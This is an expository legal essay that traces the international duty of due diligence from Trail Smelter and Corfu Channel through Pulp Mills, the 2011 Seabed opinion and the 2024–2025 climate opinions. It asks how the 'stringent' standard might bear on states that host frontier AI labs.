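# Stringent due diligence in international law, from Pulp Mills to the climate opinions, and what it would ask of states that host frontier AI labs

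## Due diligence and the duty to prevent cross-border harm

In international law, due diligence is the care that a state must take to prevent harm. It applies mainly when an activity in one state causes damage in another, such as when an upstream factory poisons a river or smoke drifts over a border. The duty to prevent, also called the no-harm rule, requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states or to areas beyond any state, such as the high seas. This duty is part of customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, so it binds even a state that has signed no treaty on the subject.

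Due diligence determines how much a state must do to prevent cross-border harm. A court that applies it looks at the state's conduct and does not treat the harm alone as proof of a breach. In decisions from 2010 to 2025, international courts held that the care required of a state increases with the danger and with the state's capacity to act. In opinions on climate change in 2024 and 2025, they called the standard "stringent". Lawyers disagree about whether that standard also applies to how states oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their arguments rely on older law, most of which developed from pollution disputes.

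### Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel

In the 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. Canada and the United States set up a tribunal to settle the dispute. In its final award in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* (1941), the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, at least where the consequences are serious and the proof is clear and convincing. It added that Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct conformed to this rule.

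The Trail Smelter tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on United States Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states over smoke and sewage. Its ruling addressed only fumes, and was a narrow basis for what later became a general duty to prevent cross-border harm.

Eight years later, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, put the point far more broadly in the *Corfu Channel case* (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, with heavy loss of life. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but they concluded that Albania must have known of them and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. They relied partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights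 of other states.

Much of the case depended on the word "knowingly". The Court refused to infer knowledge merely from Albania's control of the waters. But because a victim state can seldom obtain direct proof from inside another state's borders, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards passing British cruisers, and this vigilance became evidence against it. The Court's experts also sent a blacked-out motor vessel past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night and found that observers could hear it 1,800 metres away. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. Taken alone, this reasoning might tempt a government not to look too closely at what happens in its territory, but later law made the search for dangers part of the duty.

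### Why a state answers for its own failure and not for the company's act

A state is responsible in international law when an act or omission is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, according to the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The Commission is a body of lawyers with a United Nations mandate to codify and develop international law.

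A private company is not an organ of the state, so its conduct is ordinarily not attributed to the state unless the state instructs, directs or controls that conduct, or later adopts it as its own. This holds even if the company has its seat in the state or most of its staff are citizens. Without this rule, every state would be responsible for everything its residents and businesses did anywhere.

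A state's conduct includes its omissions. If officials ought to have regulated a dangerous plant and did not, that failure is the state's own and can breach the duty to prevent. Besson (2023) therefore treats a state's responsibility for negligence separately from its responsibility for private conduct that the law attributes to it, in her Hague Academy course *Due Diligence in International Law*.

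In 1986 an accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, and Germany took the matter up with Switzerland. According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence, because it had not prevented the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. The government was admitting a fault in its own regulation, which did not make Sandoz's spill an act of Switzerland.

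The *Trail Smelter Arbitration* award is less clear on this point. The tribunal held Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which sounds like attribution, but in the next sentence described a duty of the Canadian government to make the smelter comply. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for past damage, so the distinction made little practical difference. In light of later law, the award is best read as a case about a government's duty to control a private polluter.

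### Obligations of conduct and obligations of result

Suppose a chemical factory stands on a river a few kilometres upstream of a border. The two states could agree that the concentration of a certain solvent at the border will never exceed a fixed limit. That would be an obligation of result, a duty to achieve an outcome. A single reading above the limit would put the upstream state in breach, even if inspectors had visited the factory every week.

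They could agree instead that the upstream state will make every reasonable effort to keep the solvent out of the river. This would be an obligation of conduct, requiring the state to write safety rules, license the factory, inspect it and punish violations. The state would have met the obligation even if a valve that had passed every proper inspection burst and poisoned the neighbour's water. It would have breached the obligation if it had never sent an inspector, even if the valve happened to hold and the river stayed clean.

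It is less certain what the neighbour could do about the lucky factory. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject from 1997, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* how the Commission struggled with this question. An early outline gave the neighbour no right to bring a claim merely because the upstream state had neglected its preventive duties. A later proposal allowed redress only if the neglect led to harm. In its final commentary, the Commission accepted that an affected state might invoke state responsibility to have the duties performed. Even so, Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel both reached judges only after damage had occurred.

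A single treaty can contain both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice found that the Paris Agreement obliges each party to prepare and submit a national climate plan, which is an obligation of result, and to act with due diligence in carrying it out, which is an obligation of conduct. The Court added that the two kinds of obligation are not necessarily entirely separate.

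### The 2001 Articles on Prevention

The Commission's 2001 text is the fullest written version of the duty to prevent. Article 3 requires the "State of origin", the state in whose territory or under whose jurisdiction or control the activity takes place, to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof". Prevention comes first, and a state that cannot fully prevent the harm must make it as unlikely as possible.

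In paragraph 7 of the commentary, the International Law Commission describes the obligation to prevent harm as one of due diligence, so it is not an obligation of result. Whether a state has complied depends on its conduct. The state does not guarantee that no harm will occur, but if total prevention is impossible, it must exert its "best possible efforts" to minimise the risk.

According to other paragraphs of the commentary, such efforts require a state to inform itself about the activity, adopt policies, put them into law, and enforce that law. The state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it has a continuing duty to find out which activities in its territory are dangerous, so a government that has never looked cannot plead ignorance. Where private enterprises run the activity, the state must establish and apply a suitable regulatory framework, but it need not involve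 itself in their operations.

A state also cannot excuse itself by pointing to the weakness of its own laws. The Commission drew on the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States complained that Britain, though neutral in the American Civil War, had let the Confederacy obtain warships from British shipyards. Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States argued that diligence should be proportionate to the importance of the matter and the strength of the state. The tribunal leaned towards the American definition and objected that Britain had overlooked a neutral's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The standard is therefore international, and a government that fully enforces an inadequate statute may still fail to meet it.

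The 2001 text has two limits that affect any attempt to extend it. First, it is not a treaty, so it binds states only so far as it records customary law. Pemmaraju recalls that the General Assembly merely "took note" of it. Second, it covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile, which may count as a hazardous activity because the explosives could go off by accident, but not because someone might later fire the weapons. That distinction would matter for AI, since much of the harm that people fear would come from what users do with a model. However, the Commission adopted this second limit to keep its project manageable and to leave out the effects of monetary and social policy, so the limit does not settle how far the customary duty extends.

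### The test in the Bosnia Genocide judgment

The best-known judicial account of what diligence demands comes from a genocide case, the International Court of Justice's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), usually called the Bosnia Genocide judgment. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica. The court found that this was genocide, but that the killings were not Serbia's own act and that Serbia was not complicit in them. It still held that Serbia had breached its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

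Under the test in paragraph 430, a state has a duty of conduct to employ all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide so far as possible. It incurs responsibility if it manifestly failed to take measures that were within its power and might have helped, not merely because the killing went ahead. Judges must assess this on the concrete facts, giving particular weight to the state's capacity to influence the people likely to do the harm. That capacity depends, among other things, on the state's distance from the events and the strength of its ties to those people. Serbia's ties to the Bosnian Serb leadership counted heavily against it.

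The Court also rejected the defence that a state's best efforts would have failed anyway, which any government in a similar position would be likely to raise. One reason was that several states acting together might succeed where one could not.

How far the test applies beyond genocide is open to argument. The judges expressly declined to set a general rule for every duty to prevent, so applying paragraph 430 to a factory or a laboratory means reasoning by analogy. The analogy is fairly good on the question of influence. Serbia had to influence armed forces in another country, whereas a state can pass laws for a company on its own soil, inspect it and, if necessary, close the site.

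### Judgments and advisory opinions

Corfu Channel and Bosnia Genocide were ICJ judgments, which are final but bind only the parties to the case, and only for that case. Other states still take them into account because the Court usually follows its earlier reasoning and may apply it to them if they are respondents in a later case.

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an international body, with no defendant and no order to comply. The General Assembly requested the climate opinion in March 2023, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) addressed legal consequences in general terms, without ruling on any particular state's conduct. A government does not break the law merely by disregarding such an opinion. But if the Court has correctly described a rule of customary law, that rule binds states whether or not they accept the opinion, so a state that disagrees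 has to show that the judges misread the law. Advisory opinions can therefore carry great weight. The International Law Commission, for example, cited the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons as authority that prevention forms part of international law. The courts also announced the "stringent" standard in advisory opinions, and its force likewise depends on whether they described the law correctly.

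### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are concentrated in a few states, above all the United States and China, but their models could cause harm elsewhere. Someone in one country could use a model from another to attack a hospital network in a third, and a model that acted in ways its developers did not intend could do damage wherever it had access to computers. Most of the countries at risk have no authority over the labs. That authority lies with host states, meaning states with jurisdiction or control over a lab or over the data centres where it trains its models. Because the labs are private, their conduct is not ordinarily attributable to the host state, whose legal position resembles Canada's towards the smelter at Trail. If the duty to prevent covers harm of this kind, other states could hold the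 host state to account for what it did to learn of the danger, what rules it made for the labs and whether it enforced them.

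## Pulp Mills and the 2011 Seabed opinion: care that rises with risk

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries signed a treaty on its use, the Statute of the River Uruguay, and created a joint commission (CARU, its Spanish acronym) to manage the river. In 2002 and 2003 two European companies proposed building pulp mills on Uruguay's bank, near Fray Bentos. Uruguay authorised both mills without following the treaty's procedure, and Argentina sued. In its 2010 judgment, *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (usually called Pulp Mills), the International Court of Justice described in some detail what a diligent state does about a private polluter.

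Less than ten months later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber in Hamburg adopted that description in an opinion on deep-sea mining. It added that states owe stricter care for riskier activities, a point the Court had not made.

### Two mills on a shared river

Under Articles 7 to 12 of the 1975 treaty, a state that plans works large enough to affect navigation, the river's regime or the quality of its water must first inform CARU. The commission has 30 days to decide provisionally whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If it decides that the plan might, or cannot reach agreement, the planning state must notify its neighbour through CARU and supply enough technical data for the neighbour to judge the likely effects. The neighbour then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either can take the dispute to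 the International Court of Justice.

The Spanish company ENCE was the first to give Uruguay an environmental impact assessment, in July 2002. CARU asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again in April 2003, and received a summary for public release in May. It asked twice more for further information. Uruguay issued an initial environmental authorisation anyway on 9 October 2003, and Argentina did not get the full assessment until later that month.

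In February 2005 Uruguay authorised the second company, Finnish-owned Botnia, to build a pulp mill that *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes as one of the largest in the world. CARU had asked for information about this mill too, and Uruguay had sent it nothing. In May 2005 the two foreign ministries set up a group of technical experts to resolve the dispute within 180 days. While the group was meeting, Uruguay authorised Botnia to build a chimney and concrete foundations. The talks failed, and Argentina filed its case on 4 May 2006.

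ENCE gave up its site that September. The Botnia mill began operating in November 2007, so by the hearings in autumn 2009 the judges had almost two years of data on its discharges.

Argentina asked the Court to declare that Uruguay had broken their 1975 treaty, order it to restore the earlier situation "on the ground", which would have meant tearing down the Botnia mill, and award compensation. The Court had jurisdiction only over disputes about that treaty, so it refused to consider complaints about noise, smells and the look of the mill, which the treaty does not cover. This also limits the judgment's reach, because its main passages on due diligence interpret a treaty between two states, although the judges read that treaty in the light of general international law.

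### A breach of procedure but not of the duty to prevent pollution

The Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to inform CARU, notify Argentina and negotiate. It also found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the river.

In its defence on procedure, Uruguay first argued that CARU already knew about the mills because representatives of both companies had told it. The International Court of Justice answered that the state itself must provide the information. Uruguay also argued that its environmental legislation allowed it to authorise a project before telling Argentina, but the Court applied the ordinary rule that a state may not use its internal law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. Finally, Uruguay said that the two governments had agreed in 2004 and 2005 to handle the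 matter outside the treaty. The Court accepted that the governments could have done so, but found that Uruguay had never sent the information it promised in 2004, and that in 2005 Argentina had agreed to a forum for negotiation without waiving its other rights.

While the negotiations continued, Uruguay could not carry out or authorise any construction, including preparatory work such as foundations. Once they had failed, it could go ahead at its own risk. Argentina therefore had a right to early information and genuine talks, but no veto.

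The Court could find that Uruguay had broken only procedural rules because it rejected one of Argentina's main arguments, that a breach of procedure automatically entails a breach of substance. It saw a "functional link" between the two kinds of obligation, since consultation helps states prevent damage, but held that a state is responsible for each separately. Because the breach was only procedural, the Court held that declaring it was enough and thought it inappropriate to order the dismantling of a mill.

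Commentators have found this link hard to define precisely. The European Society of International Law's essay *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* treats impact assessment and notification as steps that due diligence requires, but notes that the Court did not go as far as Argentina wanted and finds the decision somewhat ambiguous. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, likewise reads the Court as tying notification of new projects to the customary duty of due diligence. On that reading, the outcome is awkward, because Uruguay left out one of the steps of due diligence and yet the Court found that it had met its due diligence obligation to prevent pollution. The judges probably treated notification as a distinct treaty duty with its own articles, and assessed the duty to prevent pollution mainly on how the mill had performed.

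### What the Court expects of a diligent state

Four passages of the judgment still matter beyond the dispute itself. In one of them, paragraph 101, the International Court of Justice traced the customary duty of prevention to Corfu Channel. It concluded that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to another state's environment. Responsibility in Corfu Channel had depended on what the state knew, but by 2010 the Court was describing an active duty to prevent damage.

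The judges held Uruguay to much less than the literal meaning of "all the means at its disposal", which would oblige a government to do everything it could about every factory near a border. They used milder language when they turned to the treaty's own articles on pollution.

Argentina argued that Articles 36 and 41 of the treaty, on the river's ecological balance and on pollution, create obligations of result, so that any harmful pollution would put Uruguay in breach. In paragraph 187 the Court disagreed about Article 36. It held that an obligation to adopt and enforce regulatory or administrative measures is an obligation of conduct, and that both states had to exercise due diligence in acting through CARU. In paragraph 197 it described Article 41 in the same way, and said that a state must adopt appropriate rules and measures, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement",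 and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring their activities.

The Court added that a state's rules must conform to applicable international agreements and take account of the guidelines of international technical bodies. That requirement comes from the wording of Article 41, so it is not automatically part of the general duty.

In paragraphs 204 and 205, the Court considered environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects before it goes ahead. It held that so many states accept the practice that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse effect across a border, in particular on a shared resource. It also held that a state would not have exercised due diligence if it planned works liable to affect the river without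 making such an assessment. Payne put this holding in the subtitle of a comment two days after the judgment, and Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, count the treatment of due diligence and impact assessment among the Court's welcome contributions.

The obligation leaves states a good deal of freedom, however, because general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain. The Court left the content to each state's legislation or authorisation process. The state must still take into account the nature and size of the project and its likely effects, complete the assessment before the project begins and, where necessary, monitor the effects for as long as the project lasts. Argentina complained that the Botnia assessment had neglected alternative sites and had not involved the people living along the river.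 The Court was not persuaded that Uruguay had ignored other sites. It found no legal duty to consult the local population in the instruments that Argentina cited, and found that Uruguay had consulted them.

### Proof, experts and the mill's technology

Argentina argued that the treaty takes a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay should therefore have to prove the mill harmless, or at least share the burden of proof equally. The International Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a party that asserts a fact must prove it. The precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but it did not reverse the burden. The Court did say that a respondent should cooperate by providing relevant evidence it holds. This helps a complaining state less than the Court had helped Britain in Corfu Channel, where it allowed Britain to use circumstantial evidence.

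Argentina and Uruguay both filed large volumes of scientific evidence, much of it contradictory. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank group that lends to private business, had helped to finance the Botnia mill and had commissioned its own studies. Uruguay wanted the Court to give those studies "special weight" because it considered them independent. Argentina thought that the quality of the data and analysis should count as well as the author's independence. The judges declined to rank the reports in general terms and said they would determine the facts themselves.

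The Court objected that some of the scientists had addressed it as members of the legal teams, which meant that neither the other side nor the judges could question them as witnesses. It said that people who give evidence based on scientific knowledge should testify as experts or witnesses.

In its scientific case, Argentina cited a February 2009 algal bloom and showed the judges pictures of malformed rotifers, which are microscopic water animals. The Court examined dissolved oxygen, phosphorus, phenolic substances, dioxins and effects on wildlife, and in each instance found that the evidence did not establish a breach.

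The mill's technology was also in dispute. "Best available techniques" are the most effective practical methods for limiting pollution in an industry, and a European reference document sets them out for pulp and paper. Uruguay said it had met its duty by requiring the mill to use them. The Court accepted that due diligence calls for careful consideration of a plant's technology. It found no evidence that the mill fell short of the standard in the amount of effluent it discharged per tonne of pulp, and the data collected since start-up did not show discharges above the prescribed limits. Whether a government had been diligent could therefore depend partly on what the best plants elsewhere were achieving, as well as on whether the plant obeyed local law.

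Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma agreed that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but dissented on the pollution claims. They objected mainly to the Court's method. In a joint opinion, they argued that judges cannot weigh complex scientific evidence unaided, and that the Court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined, as its rules allow. They also thought the Court was wrong to look mostly for damage that had already occurred, because the rules were meant to prevent future damage.

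The criticism has force, because if the complaining state must prove harm to judges who have no scientific help, a government that took a reckless risk and got lucky may look the same as one that took proper care. The majority did examine Uruguay's assessment and its choice of site, but most of its review of the evidence concerned what the mill had done to the water.

The Court did not state in Pulp Mills that the required care rises with the risk, though a few of its remarks point in that direction. It called vigilance "all the more important" for the river's ecological balance, because damage to the water may spread to plants, animals and soil. It repeated from an earlier case that environmental damage is often irreversible, and it let the content of an impact assessment depend on the size of the project. These remarks do not amount to a scale of care, and a duty to use "all the means at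 its disposal" leaves little room for one, since on its face it requires the same maximum effort whether the danger is large or small.

### Nauru's request

The scale came from the law of the sea. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". The Convention treats the Area's minerals as the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of mining there. A private company can explore or mine in the Area only if a state sponsors it, meaning that the state formally backs its application.

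In 2008 the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored an application from the company Nauru Ocean Resources to explore for polymetallic nodules. These are lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie loose on the ocean floor. *From the Depths* (French, 2011) quotes the Authority comparing their size and shape to potatoes. Nauru had neither the money nor the technology to mine the seabed itself. It then worried about what it would owe if the company caused damage. A state that permits mining on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own natural environment, but liability for damage in the Area might exceed everything Nauru had.

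In March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority ask for an advisory opinion. The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's draft questions with three more abstract ones: what obligations sponsoring states have, how far they are liable when a company breaks the rules, and what measures they must take. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a specialised chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which the Convention created, answered unanimously on 1 February 2011 in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). It was the Chamber's first decision.

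### "Responsibility to ensure"

Article 139 of the Convention gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that activities in the Area conform to the Convention's rules. In paragraphs 107 to 116, the Chamber rejected the reading that this phrase makes a sponsoring state the guarantor of its company's good behaviour.

The Chamber first read "responsibility" in this article as an obligation, not liability for a wrong. This meaning is clearer in the official French and Spanish texts, which use the verbs *veiller à* and *velar*, both of which suggest watching over something with care. The Chamber then explained why the Convention needs such an obligation. A treaty binds states, while a mining company exists under domestic law. Sponsorship connects the two because the sponsoring state promises, under international law, to use its power over the company.

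The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described the duty as one "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" so that the company complies. It called this an obligation of conduct and of due diligence, citing paragraphs 187 and 197 of Pulp Mills and the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary on prevention.

In paragraph 112, the Chamber gave a policy reason for due diligence that applies well beyond mining. Treaty drafters use the words "to ensure" when they think it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state. Due diligence is the compromise between the two.

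The answer was fairly reassuring for Nauru because the Chamber rejected strict liability, which is liability without fault. A sponsoring state is liable for damage its company causes only if the state failed in its own duty and someone proves that the failure led to the damage. A state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures does not have to cover what the company cannot pay. The Chamber acknowledged that this could leave victims without full compensation and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. Five months later, the Authority's Council approved Nauru's application and a similar one sponsored by Tonga.

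### Diligence as "a variable concept"

In paragraph 117 of its 2011 opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the content of due diligence is hard to describe precisely, partly because due diligence is "a variable concept". It gave two reasons why the content may change.

Measures that were diligent when a government adopted them may become inadequate as scientific or technological knowledge advances, even if the activity itself stays the same. For example, the Authority's 2000 rules for nodules referred only to the "best technology" available to the company. Its 2010 rules for polymetallic sulphides required "best environmental practices", and required them of sponsoring states as well. The Chamber took the change as a sign that states' understanding had advanced. It held that, absent a specific reason to the contrary, the older rules should be interpreted in light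 of the newer ones, so a state sponsoring nodule exploration could not rely on the 2000 standard.

The other reason is the level of risk. The Chamber put the stages of a mining project in order:

- Prospecting is the preliminary search for minerals, and is generally the least risky stage.
- Exploration is riskier. A company with exclusive rights to a site looks for deposits, analyses them, tests its collecting equipment and studies the environmental and commercial conditions.
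- Exploitation is riskiest of all. The company recovers minerals for commercial purposes and builds and operates the systems for doing so.

The Chamber concluded from this ordering that the "standard of due diligence has to be more severe for the riskier activities." A state whose company has been testing a collector on the seabed cannot assume that the same supervision will be enough when the company starts mining on a commercial scale. The state's duty becomes stricter because the activity is riskier, even if the company, the site and the text of the Convention stay the same.

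The Chamber added that different minerals might also call for different standards of diligence. Nodules lie on top of the seabed, sulphides form around hot springs in volcanic areas, and cobalt-rich crusts are fused to the rock. The Chamber did not say which was the most dangerous to mine.

In paragraph 117, the Chamber ranked the stages of seabed mining by how strict the standard of due diligence should be, but it did not say what the standard requires at each stage. It did not explain, for example, how many more inspections a state should carry out once exploitation begins, or whether a small chance of a very large accident counts as a greater risk than frequent minor damage. Prospecting, the lowest stage, does not strictly belong in the ranking, since it requires no sponsor under the Convention and the Chamber had declined to rule on it. The Chamber did say, in a passage on precaution,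 that a state may not disregard plausible indications of risk merely because the science is incomplete. But a court applying paragraph 117 would still have to decide how severe the standard should be in the case before it.

The Chamber also did not settle how much care the highest risks require. It spoke of doing "the utmost" when it explained the duty to ensure, but a few paragraphs later it spoke of measures that are "reasonably appropriate". The two phrases can be consistent if reasonable care increases with the danger, so that a reasonable government would do nearly everything it could when an activity is very hazardous. This seems the most natural reading of the opinion as a whole, though the judges did not state it explicitly.

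### The laws that a sponsoring state needs

The third question was which measures a sponsoring state must take. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered it in paragraphs 212 to 241, starting from a provision in Annex III of the Convention. That provision frees a state from liability for violations by a company it sponsors if the state has adopted "laws and regulations" and taken "administrative measures" that are reasonably appropriate, within its legal system, for securing compliance. These measures therefore serve both to keep the company within the rules and to protect the state if the company breaks them.

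The state needs legislation because some of a company's obligations can only be enforced through it, and administration because legislation may achieve little if no official checks that the company complies. The Chamber said the state's measures may include mechanisms for "active supervision" of the company. According to French, Germany quoted those words when the Authority's Council discussed the Nauru and Tonga applications in July 2011.

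A state may sponsor a company before its legislation is ready, because the company's contract with the Authority does not depend on the laws being in place. But to meet its duty of due diligence, the state must have those laws in force throughout the contract. They must also cover obligations the company still has after exploration ends, and the state must keep the laws under review so that they meet current standards.

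The Chamber concluded that a government cannot simply sign an agreement with the company instead of legislating, because Annex III refers to laws, regulations and administrative measures. It also gave three practical objections. Only the company could invoke the agreement's obligations against the state. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the state had done its duty, because nothing obliged the parties to publish an agreement or even to make one. And the sponsor's role is to serve the interest that all states share in the proper running of the Area, which a private agreement between a government and a company does not do. A state may still use such an agreement in addition to its legislation.

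The Chamber treated the content of the laws as a policy choice for each state and offered only "general considerations". A state might make rules about a company's finances and technical ability, the conditions for obtaining sponsorship, and penalties for violations. The Chamber noted mining laws in Germany and the Czech Republic but did not declare either sufficient.

The state's discretion nevertheless has limits. The state must weigh the relevant options objectively and in good faith, and its choice must be reasonable, not arbitrary, and conducive to the benefit of mankind as a whole. It must make the company's obligations enforceable. Its environmental rules may be stricter than the Authority's but not weaker. If it acts unreasonably, the Convention allows a challenge before the Chamber. A government could therefore assign supervision to, say, a licensing agency or a department of its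 mining ministry, but the supervision must be effective.

The Chamber also held that a sponsoring state has "direct obligations", which it must meet independently of its duty to control the company. These include assisting the Authority, applying a precautionary approach and providing a way for victims of pollution to claim compensation. Most of the obligations apply equally to rich and poor states, but what precaution requires depends on a state's capabilities. A state that breaches a direct obligation cannot rely on the exemption from liability, however good its legislation.

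### What rests on the seabed treaty and what is general law

French warns against extrapolating too broadly from a unique regime. The warning applies most strongly to the answer on national measures. A state chooses whether to sponsor a company, even one of its own nationality, and when it does, it issues a certificate assuming responsibility. An ordinary state with a dangerous factory on its soil has made no such declaration. The sponsor also has an international rulebook to enforce, with a regulator and a written contract for each company, whereas a state under the general duty to prevent harm has nothing comparable. The floor for environmental standards, the exemption from liability and the requirement to act for the benefit of mankind all depend on the Convention.

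Liability also differs, because the Convention makes a sponsoring state liable only if damage occurs. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted that this is an exception to customary law, under which a state can be responsible for breaching an obligation even when no material damage results. The customary rule helps a neighbouring state that wants to complain about a badly supervised factory before any accident.

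Other parts of the opinion have a firmer basis in general international law. The Chamber drew its account of due diligence from Pulp Mills and the International Law Commission, neither of which dealt with the seabed. It held that impact assessment is a general obligation under customary law, and suggested that the Court's reasoning about shared rivers may also apply to areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. The opinion bases the requirement of laws and administrative supervision on the Convention, but paragraph 197 of Pulp Mills requires much the same through rules, vigilant enforcement and control of private operators. The Chamber's textual reason for finding a contract alone insufficient applies only to the Convention, but its concern that outsiders could neither check a private agreement nor rely on it would arise wherever a state owes a duty to others.

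The sliding scale in paragraph 117 is probably also general law. The Chamber used mining to illustrate it but did not derive it from any article of the Convention. Surprisingly, it also cited no authority for the scale, although some existed. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, which the judges quoted on the meaning of due diligence, described the standard as proportional to the degree of risk, with much more care required for ultrahazardous activities. The *Alabama* tribunal had favoured a proportionate standard in 1872. A state arguing that the scale applies only to the seabed would have to explain why the same idea appears in texts about factories and warships.

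## The 2024 and 2025 climate opinions and the "stringent" standard

In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that care must increase with risk, but it left open how much care a very grave risk requires. In May 2024 the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), to which the Chamber belongs, applied the same idea to greenhouse gases in *Request for an Advisory Opinion* and called the required standard of due diligence "stringent". The International Court of Justice used the same word in July 2025 to describe the standard under customary law, so the standard no longer depended on a treaty about the sea.

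Neither court defined "stringent". The best guides to its meaning are the reasons the judges gave for it and the International Court of Justice's most detailed application of it, which concerns the climate plans that states file under the 2015 Paris Agreement.

### A request from small island states

In October 2021 a group of small island states concluded an agreement that set up the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. They authorised it to ask ITLOS for advisory opinions on the law of the sea. When the Commission filed its request in December 2022, it had six members: Antigua and Barbuda, Tuvalu, Palau, Niue, Vanuatu and Saint Lucia. It asked what the parties to the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea must do about marine pollution caused by greenhouse gas emissions, and what they must do to protect the marine environment from climate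 change.

Thirty-one parties to the Convention, among them China, the United Kingdom and the European Union, sent written statements within the time limit. The Tribunal's 21 judges answered unanimously. EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* points out that the judges addressed only "primary obligations", meaning what states must do, and not the legal consequences of a breach.

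The Convention has no article on climate change, so much of the request depended on its definition of marine pollution. According to the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, the Tribunal drew three criteria from that definition: there must be a substance or energy, humans must introduce it into the marine environment directly or indirectly, and harmful effects must result or be likely to result.

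The judges treated carbon dioxide from human activity, which dissolves in seawater and mixes into the deep ocean, as a substance that people introduce directly into the sea. Greenhouse gases also trap heat, which the ocean stores. Because heat is a form of energy, the judges found that people introduce energy into the sea indirectly. For evidence of harm, they relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which had found that ocean warming accounts for 91 per cent of the heating in the climate system. States had also acknowledged the harm in the climate treaties.

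On this reading, a coal-fired power station hundreds of kilometres inland pollutes the sea, and a government's supervision of it falls under the Convention.

### From Article 194 to due diligence

Article 194 is the Convention's main provision on pollution. Its first paragraph requires states to take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from any source, using the best practicable means they have and acting in accordance with their capabilities. ITLOS read "necessary" broadly, to cover measures that make it possible to achieve this aim as well as those that are indispensable to it.

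This does not oblige states to end all emissions at once. The Tribunal pointed out that the gases already in the atmosphere would keep harming the sea even if emissions stopped. States have to reduce and control the existing pollution and eventually prevent it altogether.

Most participants thought that Article 194 imposes an obligation of conduct. Some argued that it is partly an obligation of result, because a state must adopt all the necessary measures even if it cannot guarantee that they will work. Another argument was that it requires a result in the government's own activities and due diligence over everyone else's. The Tribunal rejected these arguments. It asked whether a state must achieve the prevention of pollution itself, and concluded from the text and the circumstances that it need not. Private parties carry out most of the polluting activities, and the Tribunal thought it unreasonable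 to hold a diligent state responsible simply because pollution had occurred.

The state must have a working national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make it function. The Tribunal quoted paragraph 197 of Pulp Mills for this, but was more explicit that the vigilance must be enough to make the system work efficiently towards the objective of the obligation. A state would therefore fall short if it faithfully enforced rules that could never control the pollution.

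### Measures "determined objectively"

In paragraph 206, ITLOS accepted that Article 194 leaves each state to decide which measures are necessary. It held, however, that these are not whatever the state deems necessary and "should be determined objectively". A government must therefore be able to defend its choice on grounds that others can check. Otherwise, an obligation of conduct would do little to constrain it.

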